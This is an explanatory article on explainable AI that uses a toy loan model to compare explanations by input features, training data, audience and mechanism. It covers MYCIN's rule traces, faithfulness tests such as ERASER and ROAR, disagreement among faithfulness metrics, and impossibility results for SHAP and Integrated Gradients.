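# Explaining AI outputs by input features, training data and audience, and whether such explanations are faithful to the mechanism

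## Opaque models and the kinds of explanation given for them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output. It exists because most current AI systems are produced by an automatic fitting process rather than written by programmers, so even the people who built a system can't tell how it gets from an input to an output just by inspecting it. Researchers explain outputs by identifying the parts of the input that mattered most, identifying the examples the system learned from, giving reasons worded for a particular audience, or describing the system's internal computation. Any of these explanations can be convincing but wrong about the system.

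### A refused loan

Consider a bank that lends on the output of a model. For each applicant the bank enters two yes/no facts, high income and high savings, as 1 for yes and 0 for no. These inputs are the model's features. The model computes a score, and the bank approves the loan if the score is above zero:

score = 2 × income + 2 × savings − 3

An applicant with a high income and high savings scores 1 and gets the loan. An applicant with high savings but without a high income scores −1, and the bank turns her down. It would also turn down someone with only a high income (−1) or with neither (−3).

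A model in this sense is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The numbers 2, 2 and −3 are its parameters. A training algorithm found them from records of past loans; nobody at the bank chose them. The algorithm starts with arbitrary parameters, turns each past borrower's score into a probability of repayment, compares that with what the borrower did, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The direction of the adjustment comes from the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the error rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. The algorithm lowers parameters whose entries are positive and raises those whose entries are negative.

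Suppose all three parameters start at 0, so that every borrower gets a 50% chance of repaying, and the first record is of someone with high income and high savings who repaid. Under the usual error measure, the gradient is −0.5 for each parameter, and a step of size one raises all three to 0.5. The next record is of a borrower with high savings but not high income, who defaulted. The model now gives that borrower a 73% chance of repaying. The gradient is 0.73 for the savings parameter and the constant, and 0 for the income parameter, because income was 0 in this record. The step lowers the savings parameter and the constant to −0.23 and leaves the income parameter at 0.5. After many more records, the parameters stop changing much. Every record has changed them a little, so it makes sense to ask which records contributed to a decision.

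The mechanism is the internal computation that turns an input into an output, and it is distinct from the function. Imagine a program that checks income first, refuses the applicant if income is low, and reads the savings entry only if income is high. It makes the same decisions as the sum for all four possible applicants. But telling the refused applicant "Your savings counted in your favour" would be accurate only if the sum had made the decision, because her savings raised her score in the sum by 2, while the program refuses her without reading them.

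Three parameters are easy to print and read, and in the loan model each weight belongs to a named feature. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company had put a model with a trillion parameters online for anyone to download. Reading them at one per second without a break would take more than 31,000 years, and the reader would learn little. In a large language model, the parameters mostly multiply the results of other multiplications, layer upon layer, and few of the intermediate results correspond to anything people have a word for.

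### When the explanation was a record of the computation

Older AI systems did not have this problem. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, used rules that the team had written with medical experts. Under one rule, an organism that is gram-negative and spherical is probably Neisseria, with a certainty of 0.8. Programs of this type were called expert systems.

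MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule under consideration as LISP code. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. In the later version that Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN stored a tree of its goals during a consultation, with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether each rule had succeeded.

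In one example, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN prints Rule 37, under which a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that can live with or without oxygen probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae if the patient did not catch it in hospital. Typing WHY again moves up the tree to the rule that uses this category to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the tree to show where a finding came from. For the finding about oxygen, MYCIN prints the number of the rule that produced it, and for the gram stain it prints that the physician supplied the answer at question 11. MYCIN could also explain why it had not made a decision, by reporting what had stopped the relevant rules from applying.

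MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying rules, so an explanation "can simply entail printing each rule", as Scott and colleagues put it. Such a trace could hardly name the wrong rules.

MYCIN's explanations could leave out a great deal, though. Clancey describes this problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, having found it when he tried to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule bars tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule doesn't include that reason, so MYCIN couldn't give it to a student who wanted to know why the rule was right. The order of MYCIN's questions often had no medical reason either, because the program tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. A physician got an accurate account of what the program had done, but had to look elsewhere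 to find out whether the medicine was sound.

The traces were readable because people had written the rules, a reason that does not apply to trained models. Around 1975, Clancey labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". In 1993, he thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

### Four answers to "why?"

The MYCIN team wanted explanations for understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A rule trace could serve all of these purposes at once, though imperfectly, and anyone it persuaded had at least seen the computation. A trained model has no such rules to print, so people turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Because the explanation is produced separately from the model's computation, it can persuade people without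 describing what the model did. Some researchers instead build models that are interpretable by design, which people can read without a separate explainer.

Four kinds of answer are in use, and each answers a different question about the refused loan.

- An explanation by influential features answers the question "which parts of this input pushed the output up or down?" For the sum, her lack of a high income kept the score below zero and her savings raised it.
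- An explanation by training examples answers "which past cases made the model behave this way?" The bank might point to earlier borrowers with savings and low incomes who defaulted.
- An explanation worded for the listener answers "what does this person need to know for what she wants to do next?" The applicant may want to hear that with a high income she would have got the loan; an auditor may care more about how the model treats a thousand applicants.
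- An explanation by internal mechanism answers "what steps inside the model led from this input to this output?" Here the model added two weighted features to a constant.

A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The full list of past defaulters, for instance, does not show whether the model adds up features or checks them in turn. The questions also require different kinds of access. Anyone who can submit applications and see the results can estimate which features matter. Tracing a decision to past borrowers requires the training records and usually gradients, and describing the mechanism requires the model's internals. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may not have the records, gradients or internals.

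Governments have asked for something from each of these categories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, issued the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. The May 2024 version calls on those who build or run AI systems to give plain information, "where feasible and useful", on the "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, so that the people it affects can understand it. A separate clause calls for information that lets people challenge an output that harms them.

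In the transparency principle of the OECD Recommendation, "factors" are roughly input features, "sources of data" can include training examples, and "processes" and "logic" come close to mechanism. The principle joins these terms with "and/or", so a provider can choose which to explain, and it has no test of whether the information is true of the model. The OECD's commentary on the principle, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, adds that a provider may also explain why similar-looking cases had different outcomes. It also warns that explainability can reduce accuracy when it requires cutting the variables down to a number people can follow. The Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike the laws that give people a right to an explanation.

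### What people use and what researchers study

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its share in one output, was by far the most common type, used by 70.6%. Those 24 people named 16 different techniques. Of all 34 respondents, 52.9% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. The most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to enhance trust, at 58.8% each. Only three people (8.8%) aimed to comply with regulations.

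An explanation is faithful if it correctly represents what it claims to describe in the model. Of the respondents, 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Most of that group had expected their explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their existing beliefs. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge (44.1%), is also a weak test of faithfulness. If the bank's model had learned to refuse people on absurd grounds, a loan officer would find a faithful explanation absurd but would accept an unfaithful one that mentioned income.

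To see what researchers study, the same team had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes/no questions about the claims in each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The team also answered the questions by hand in 25 cases and agreed with the model in 88% of them.

| Kind of explanation | Respondents who had used it | Papers mainly about it |
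|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 70.6% | 18% |
| Concepts | 29.4% | 31% |
| Internal mechanism | 11.8% | 19% |
| Training data attribution | 8.8% | 2% |

Concept-based explanations describe a model's internal activity by patterns that people recognise, such as stripes in a picture. Training data attribution gives each training example a score for its effect on the model's behaviour. (Its share of papers comes to 2.7% as an average over the conferences.)

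Research and practice differ mainly on feature attribution. Seven in ten respondents had used it, but fewer than one paper in five is about it. Slightly more papers are about internal mechanism, although only four of the 34 respondents had used such methods. Respondents could tick several kinds, and the categories of papers overlap. Also, 70.6% of respondents worked in universities and 17.6% in industry, so "practice" here largely means academics applying the tools. The gap on feature attribution is probably too wide to be explained by these limitations alone. The gap on training data attribution is based on three people, and there is hardly any gap on concepts.

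The survey figures also leave out nine people who had worked only with models that are interpretable by design. All nine said this had helped them significantly or moderately. Half of the 617 papers described such models as their main subject.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field should have settled what an explanation is for before inventing methods. Of the papers they counted, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined explainability, and 11% reported a study with users. They want researchers to state first what they are explaining, to whom and for what use, and then to test the explanation against that use. They consider faithfulness alone insufficient, because a loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved at a different age has a faithful explanation but cannot act on it.

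Deep learning also grew by trial and error, with theory coming later. The team answers this objection by arguing that deep learning had accuracy scores to show whether a new idea worked, while research on explanations has no comparable signal. That seems right for explanations meant to help users, which are the team's main target; they exempt work on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. In their own survey, 76.5% of respondents found their explanations significantly or moderately helpful, but this may not be a counterexample, because people who liked the tools may have been more willing to respond. The team also cites earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

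The test an explanation must pass depends on its purpose, as the refused loan shows. If the bank tells the applicant that a high income would have got her the loan, it can test the claim by running her application again with only her income changed. If it tells its engineers that the model adds up two weighted features, that test is not enough, because the program that checks income first would pass it too.

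## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation's faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model, while its plausibility depends on the people who read it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating the two because many researchers conflated them. In one design they describe, a second network is trained on human-written reasons to write a reason for each output of the first. It learns to produce the kind of reason a person would give, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the first network's computation. If a judge sees such a reason next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, the judge may mistake it for the model's actual basis. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

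An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users do better at their task by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human ratings, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with reasons that people have marked as correct, because those marks record what the model should have relied on. This rules out comparison with expert knowledge, the most common check in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

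### The model and the world

A faithful explanation can describe a bad model. If the bank's model turns down a reliable borrower, a faithful explanation shows how the error arose, which the engineers need to know to fix it.

Scientists often train a model on brain scans or market data and then explain the model, hoping to learn how brains or markets work. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference fails no matter how good the model and the explanation become. Researchers check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the process that produces the outcomes, so neither can show that the model works the same way as that process.

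In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Heatmaps of the networks' decisions partly highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The team confirmed that the heatmaps were right about the model by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image, which changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

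Testing at new hospitals exposed that problem, but it can't expose every problem of this kind. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table at every hospital available for testing. A model that relies on posture would then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, and would pass every validation. A sick patient lying like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but the data include no such patient. Someone would have to create the case, for instance by editing an image, which requires already knowing which parts of the image show disease and which show posture.

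Oh and Jin then remove the spurious feature altogether. They imagine two models that both match the phenomenon on every possible input, though only one shares its structure. The models' faithful explanations differ, but both models score perfectly on reliability and both explanations score perfectly on faithfulness, so a scientist who has only one of the models can't tell from the scores whether it is the one that resembles nature. She could restrict the model in advance to the causal structure she believes in, but a faithful explanation would then report the structure she had supplied.

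Oh and Jin object to treating a reliable model's explanation as a conclusion about the world without testing it by other means. They do not object to using the model for prediction or to treating its explanation as a hypothesis. For example, a faithful explanation of a bank's model can support the claim that a high income got an applicant her loan, because that claim is about the model, but showing that a high income makes people repay requires evidence about borrowers.

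### Faithful to what?

An explanation can describe a model's input-output behaviour (which output it gives for each input), the effect of its training data (how that behaviour would differ if the training set had lacked certain records), or its internal computation, also called its mechanism. It can be faithful to one of these without describing the others.

Suppose either of two small programs could replace the bank's model. Both read the applicant's income and savings. One multiplies the two numbers, and the other returns the smaller one. The bank approves the loan if the result is above 0.3.

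| Income | Savings | Multiply | Take the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

On yes/no inputs, the programs always give the same result, and they make the same decisions as the bank's weighted sum. Submitting yes/no applications therefore yields the same data from both, so no method that uses those data alone can identify which program is running. The explanation "The result is 1 only if both features are 1" is faithful to the behaviour of both programs on yes/no inputs but does not describe the mechanism. "The program compares the two features and returns the smaller" does describe a mechanism, but it is true of only one of the programs.

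Neither statement is about the training data. A programmer might have written either program by hand, in which case past borrowers had no effect on it. If a training algorithm produced it, many different sets of records could have led to the same program.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The two loan programs are a counterexample, as long as the inputs are yes or no. A method that described them differently would be correct about their mechanisms but would fail the test.

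Someone who cares only about behaviour may still need to know the mechanism. Suppose the bank starts grading income and savings on a scale from 0 to 1. The program that takes the smaller number approves an applicant at (0.5, 0.5), while the program that multiplies turns her down. Nobody could have predicted this from the programs' identical outputs on the four yes/no inputs, but anyone who had read the code could have. With two features, the bank could also find the difference by running the new applications through both programs. Such testing becomes less practical as the number of possible inputs grows, and it is impossible when the people who must approve the model can't yet produce the inputs it will meet. If the bank only ever enters 0 and 1, the difference between the programs will never affect an applicant.

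### A condition that experiments can check

The phrase "correctly represents" is too vague to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, 2026) replaces it with two conditions for explanations that consist of scores. The tester first specifies a family of interventions, such as removing any one feature, and a tolerance ξ.

- **Agreement:** for every intervention in the family, the change in output that the scores predict must lie within the tolerance of the change that actually occurs, so |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
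- **Validity:** the model's training must have covered the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce.

Suppose an applicant has both features at 1, and "removing" a feature means setting it to 0. Both programs output 1 for her, and removing either income or savings lowers the output to 0. A score of 1 for each feature predicts both changes exactly. If the family also includes removing both features at once, those scores predict a drop of 2, but the output falls by only 1. Scores of ½ each predict the joint removal correctly but are off by ½ for each single removal. Scores of ⅔ each minimize the largest error. They are off by ⅓ for all three changes, and no pair of scores can keep every error below ⅓ because the three errors always sum to at least 1.

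The same scores can therefore pass or fail depending on the family and the tolerance, and a claim of faithfulness is incomplete if it includes neither. In *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, a talk he gave before the Guide Labs paper, Adebayo used a narrower definition, under which a score must indicate how much removing that one feature changes the output. Scores of 1 and 1 would satisfy it. The tolerance also meets an earlier demand from Jacovi and Goldberg. They argued that an explanation will be wrong somewhere because it simplifies the model, so researchers should measure how faithful it is and for which inputs instead of looking for a single counterexample.

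Interventions on yes/no inputs cannot distinguish the two loan programs, so Madsen and colleagues also allow interventions on internal states. The program that takes the smaller number must first determine which feature is smaller, while the program that multiplies makes no such comparison. If income is 1 and savings are 0, reversing the result of the comparison makes the first program return 1 instead of 0. An explanation that describes the comparison predicts this change.

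The validity condition is more debatable. If the bank's model was trained only on yes/no records, a correct prediction of its output at (0.5, 0.5) satisfies agreement but fails validity, even though the bank may need that prediction before it changes its forms. The condition also suits Guide Labs, which trained its model, Steerling-8B, on inputs with missing words. But the condition makes sense when an intervention is meant to represent the absence of a feature, as in the most common tests of faithfulness.

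### Deleting features

In a deletion test, the tester removes features and watches the output. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two such measures in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that mark the passages of a text supporting their answers. Both start from the model's score for its original answer:

comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score with the named features removed

sufficiency = score on the full input − score with only the named features kept

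An explanation scores well when comprehensiveness is high, meaning the model needed the named features, and sufficiency is low, meaning those features were enough. Suppose the explanation names only income for the applicant with both features at 1. Removing income takes the output from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible value. Keeping only income also gives 0, so sufficiency is 1, the worst possible value. If the bank instead approved anyone with either feature, both measures would be 0, which is the worst value for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency.

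In the loan example, 0 is an ordinary value that means "no", but a photograph has no such value for a missing pixel. Testers paint the pixel grey or black, and in a text they delete the word or replace it with a special token. The model may never have been trained on inputs like these. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs, but on only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A classifier that they trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original classifier failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

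In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to deletion tests that use inputs unlike the training data, because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned. They agree that replacing the features caused the drop in a given trained model's output. But suppose a language model is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and a tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in that training. The model's output for the mask depends largely on things like the random numbers its training started from, so the importance score does too.

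Hooker and colleagues test explanation methods with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use one explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They train five new classifiers from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy. The better the method, the faster accuracy should fall as more pixels are replaced. Three widely used methods did no better than ranking the pixels at random, while two that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

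An artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, shows what retraining adds. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features at the top. Deleting features in that order without retraining the model makes accuracy drop quickly, so the ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy doesn't drop until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, are gone and deletion reaches the informative ones.

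ROAR tests new classifiers rather than the one whose decisions need explaining, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues accept. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely also informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, the original may still have relied on those pixels, because a new classifier can find the same information elsewhere in the picture.

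Even when accuracy falls after retraining, the explanation may not be faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two features in which the correct label equals the first feature. A faithful method names whichever feature the model relies on, which is sometimes the second. A method that always names the first feature gives no information about the model, yet it gets a better ROAR score, because every deletion removes the information needed to predict the label. With photographs, ROAR similarly rewards heatmaps for covering whole objects, whether or not the model relied on them. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. On a set of bird photographs, deleting a random rectangle covering half the picture left retrained classifiers with 28% accuracy, against 71% when the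 deleted pixels were scattered.

Hase and colleagues keep the original model and change its training instead. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with most of its words removed at random, so the model has been trained on such inputs before it is tested. Accuracy on ordinary texts dropped by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. This method meets the validity condition and, unlike ROAR, can test a single explanation of the model in use. But it needs the cooperation of whoever trains the model, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use it.

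### Whether the tests agree

Two tests can disagree even when they use the same model and the same deletions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a model that has four yes/no features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The paper compares three sets of scores on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are calculated using the two highest-scoring features in each set.

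| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The scores in the top row perfectly predict the effect of removing any one feature. But features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other, so removing just one lowers the output by 2 or 1, while removing both lowers it by 19. Infidelity does not capture this because it is computed here from single-feature removals.

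How often tests disagree varies a good deal. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to models that read scanned documents and checked whether different measures ranked the methods alike. Several deletion-based measures, including sufficiency, correlated strongly, but infidelity and a measure called monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Infidelity agreed more with another measure in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which compares a new measure with older ones on the same models and data. The new measure's rank correlation was 0.433 with infidelity and 0.452 with faithfulness correlation, another deletion-based measure.

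Results are worse for explanations in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports two pass/fail tests of such explanations on common-sense questions. Averaged over four language models, the tests gave opposite results on 48% of the items, close to the 50% expected from flipping two fair coins.

Agreement between tests would not prove them right either, since they could share a mistake. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four measures on a case where the correct explanation is known. They trained decision trees, which reach an output by checking one pixel after another, and used the pixels on the path as the explanation. A sound measure should give this explanation a perfect score. All four fell short, the best by 30%, and the researchers concluded that none was reliable enough for real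 use.

That conclusion may be too harsh. The list of pixels is certainly faithful to the mechanism, but the team weighted each pixel by how well its check had sorted the training examples, while the measures test how the output responds when someone changes that pixel in this image. A pixel can do well on one and badly on the other, so this mismatch may explain part of the shortfall. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead edits the model so that the experimenters know which of two explanations is faithful, then counts how often a measure scores that one higher.

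When measures of faithfulness disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several diverse ones and reporting where they conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prefer to choose measures according to how the explanation will be used. In their view, only that use can settle which altered inputs to compare, what result counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results, because the word "faithful" leaves these choices open. Reporting several measures is sensible when nobody has said what the explanation is for, but most of the conflict goes away once that is specified. If the bank tells an applicant that her income was enough to get her the loan, the relevant measure is sufficiency, and a high comprehensiveness score is not evidence for that claim.

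## Explanations by influential input features

With feature attribution, a bank could tell an applicant that her income raised her result by 0.4 and her savings raised it by 0.3. People readily take such scores as a guide to what would happen if her income or savings changed. Whether the scores are a reliable guide to this depends on how the method computes them. SHAP is a good method to check first because it has an exact formula.

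### How SHAP shares out a prediction

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

To credit a feature, SHAP has to compare the model's output with and without it, but the model can't run on an incomplete application. SHAP therefore needs a value function, v, which assigns an output to every subset J of the features. In a common version, v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J keep the applicant's values and the others take values drawn at random from the data.

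Suppose the bank's Model A outputs 1 for an applicant with both high income and high savings, and 0 for anyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have high savings, and neither makes the other more likely. For an applicant who has both:

- v(no features) = 1/4, because one applicant in four has both.
- v(income) = 1/2, because a person with her income has high savings half the time.
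- v(savings) = 1/2, for the same reason.
- v(income and savings) = 1, her own output.

Adding income first lifts the value from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. Adding it after savings lifts the value from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. SHAP averages the gains over both orders, so income gets a score of 3/8, and savings get 3/8 by the same calculation. For a model with d features, the score of feature j is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

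where the sum runs over every subset J that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in J come before j. With 20 features, each score has more than half a million terms, so software usually estimates it from a sample.

The applicant's two scores sum to 3/4, the difference between her output of 1 and the average output of 1/4. For every model, the scores sum to the prediction minus the average, because the gains in any order add up to that difference. This property is called completeness.

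The scores also depend on how the value function fills in missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a "conditional" version, which draws their values only from people who match the applicant on the features in J. The two versions can differ whenever features are related. Suppose high income and high savings always go together, and the model outputs income. For an applicant with both, the random version gives income 1/2 and savings 0. The conditional version gives each 1/4, because anyone with high savings also has a high income. Savings therefore gets credit even though the model does not use it. The random version avoids this, but only by running the model on people with a high income and low savings, who do not exist in this population.

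### Two models with the same scores

Now compare Model A with Model B, which outputs −1/2 + 3/4 × income + 3/4 × savings.

| Income | Savings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model B's average output is also 1/4. For the applicant with both features, adding income raises the value by 3/8 whether it is added before or after savings, so income again scores 3/8, as do savings. She gets the same prediction and the same explanation from both models.

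Suppose she then spends her savings. Model A's output drops to 0 and Model B's to 0.25. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.2, it rejects her under Model A and approves her under Model B. At that threshold, approval requires both features under Model A, but either one is enough under Model B.

The SHAP score of 3/8 is correct in all four cases. In Model A it is the average of two unequal gains, 1/4 and 1/2, which hides the inequality that matters to her. If she spent her savings, she would lose 1 under Model A. Even the larger gain is smaller than that loss because SHAP compares her with a mixture of people with and without savings.

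Changing the comparison creates the same problem with a different pair of models. If SHAP compares her with one fixed person who has neither feature, her scores become 1/2 each under Model A and 3/4 each under Model B, so the two models can be distinguished. But a third model, which outputs half of income plus half of savings, now gives her the same prediction and scores as Model A. Without savings, its output for her would be 0.5.

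### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the model near one input with a simpler one. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. The weights are the scores. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write it, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

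Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the input, and Ω(g) penalises using many features. SHAP solves a problem of the same form with weights taken from game theory.

If all four kinds of applicant count equally, the best weighted sum for Model A is −1/4 + 1/2 × income + 1/2 × savings. LIME would thus distinguish Model A from Model B, whose weights it would recover exactly. But its approximation of Model A predicts 0.25 for our applicant without savings, just enough for approval, whereas Model A outputs 0. Whoever runs LIME also has to decide what counts as close, and different choices can give different scores.

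Integrated Gradients, published by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, needs access to the model's gradients, here the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. If an output has levelled off, its gradient is near zero even for the feature that raised it. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b, such as an all-black picture, to the input x:

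scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

For the loan program that multiplies income by savings, the path can run from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At a fraction α of the way, both features equal α. The product rises with income at a rate equal to savings, which is α at that point. This rate averages 1/2 over the path, and the same is true for savings, so each feature scores 1/2. The scores sum to the output minus the baseline's output, so this method is complete too.

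### Predicting what a change would do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that pairs like models A and B exist for every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

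The proof is easiest to follow for a model with a single feature, such as income scaled from 0 to 1. If an applicant at 0.5 gets an output of 0.6 and the average output is 0.4, completeness requires her income's score to be the difference, 0.2. The model's output could be rising or falling with income around 0.5, as long as its values elsewhere keep the average at 0.4. The score is 0.2 in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

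The theorem limits any rule that uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls. The rule's lowest chance of being right among models that rise and its lowest chance among models that fall sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The same limit applies to two practical tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve her result. In a search for spurious features, an engineer wants to know whether the output responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

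The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the comparison data include values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Models A and B illustrate the result, but the theorem does not cover them because a yes/no feature has no other values close to 1. The theorem does not apply to linear models either.

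Researchers have drawn the kind of inference that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival measure. That conclusion may be true, but Shapley values near zero don't guarantee it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, since a theorem about possible models might not matter in practice. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 test inputs per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores had predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because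 the networks had learned fairly simple functions, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

Running the model on the changed input avoids the problem. For spurious features, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough queries will find any sizeable effect, provided a known limit L applies to how fast the output can change. Suppose the feature may move by δ and the engineer wants to catch a change in output of ε. Their formula puts the chance of catching it with n random queries at

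1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of success. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The impossibility result still holds for models whose rate of change is limited in this way, so querying can work on these models even though the scores fail. The researchers say a similar argument applies to recourse, but they do not prove it.

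### What an explanation rules out

People who see an explanation usually know something about the model already, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) includes this knowledge in its definition of an informative explanation. An applicant, for example, starts with a set of models she considers possible. She can discard those that would have given her a different prediction, and then those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero chance that, for a randomly drawn group of other applicants, it rules out some combination of outputs that the prediction alone left possible.

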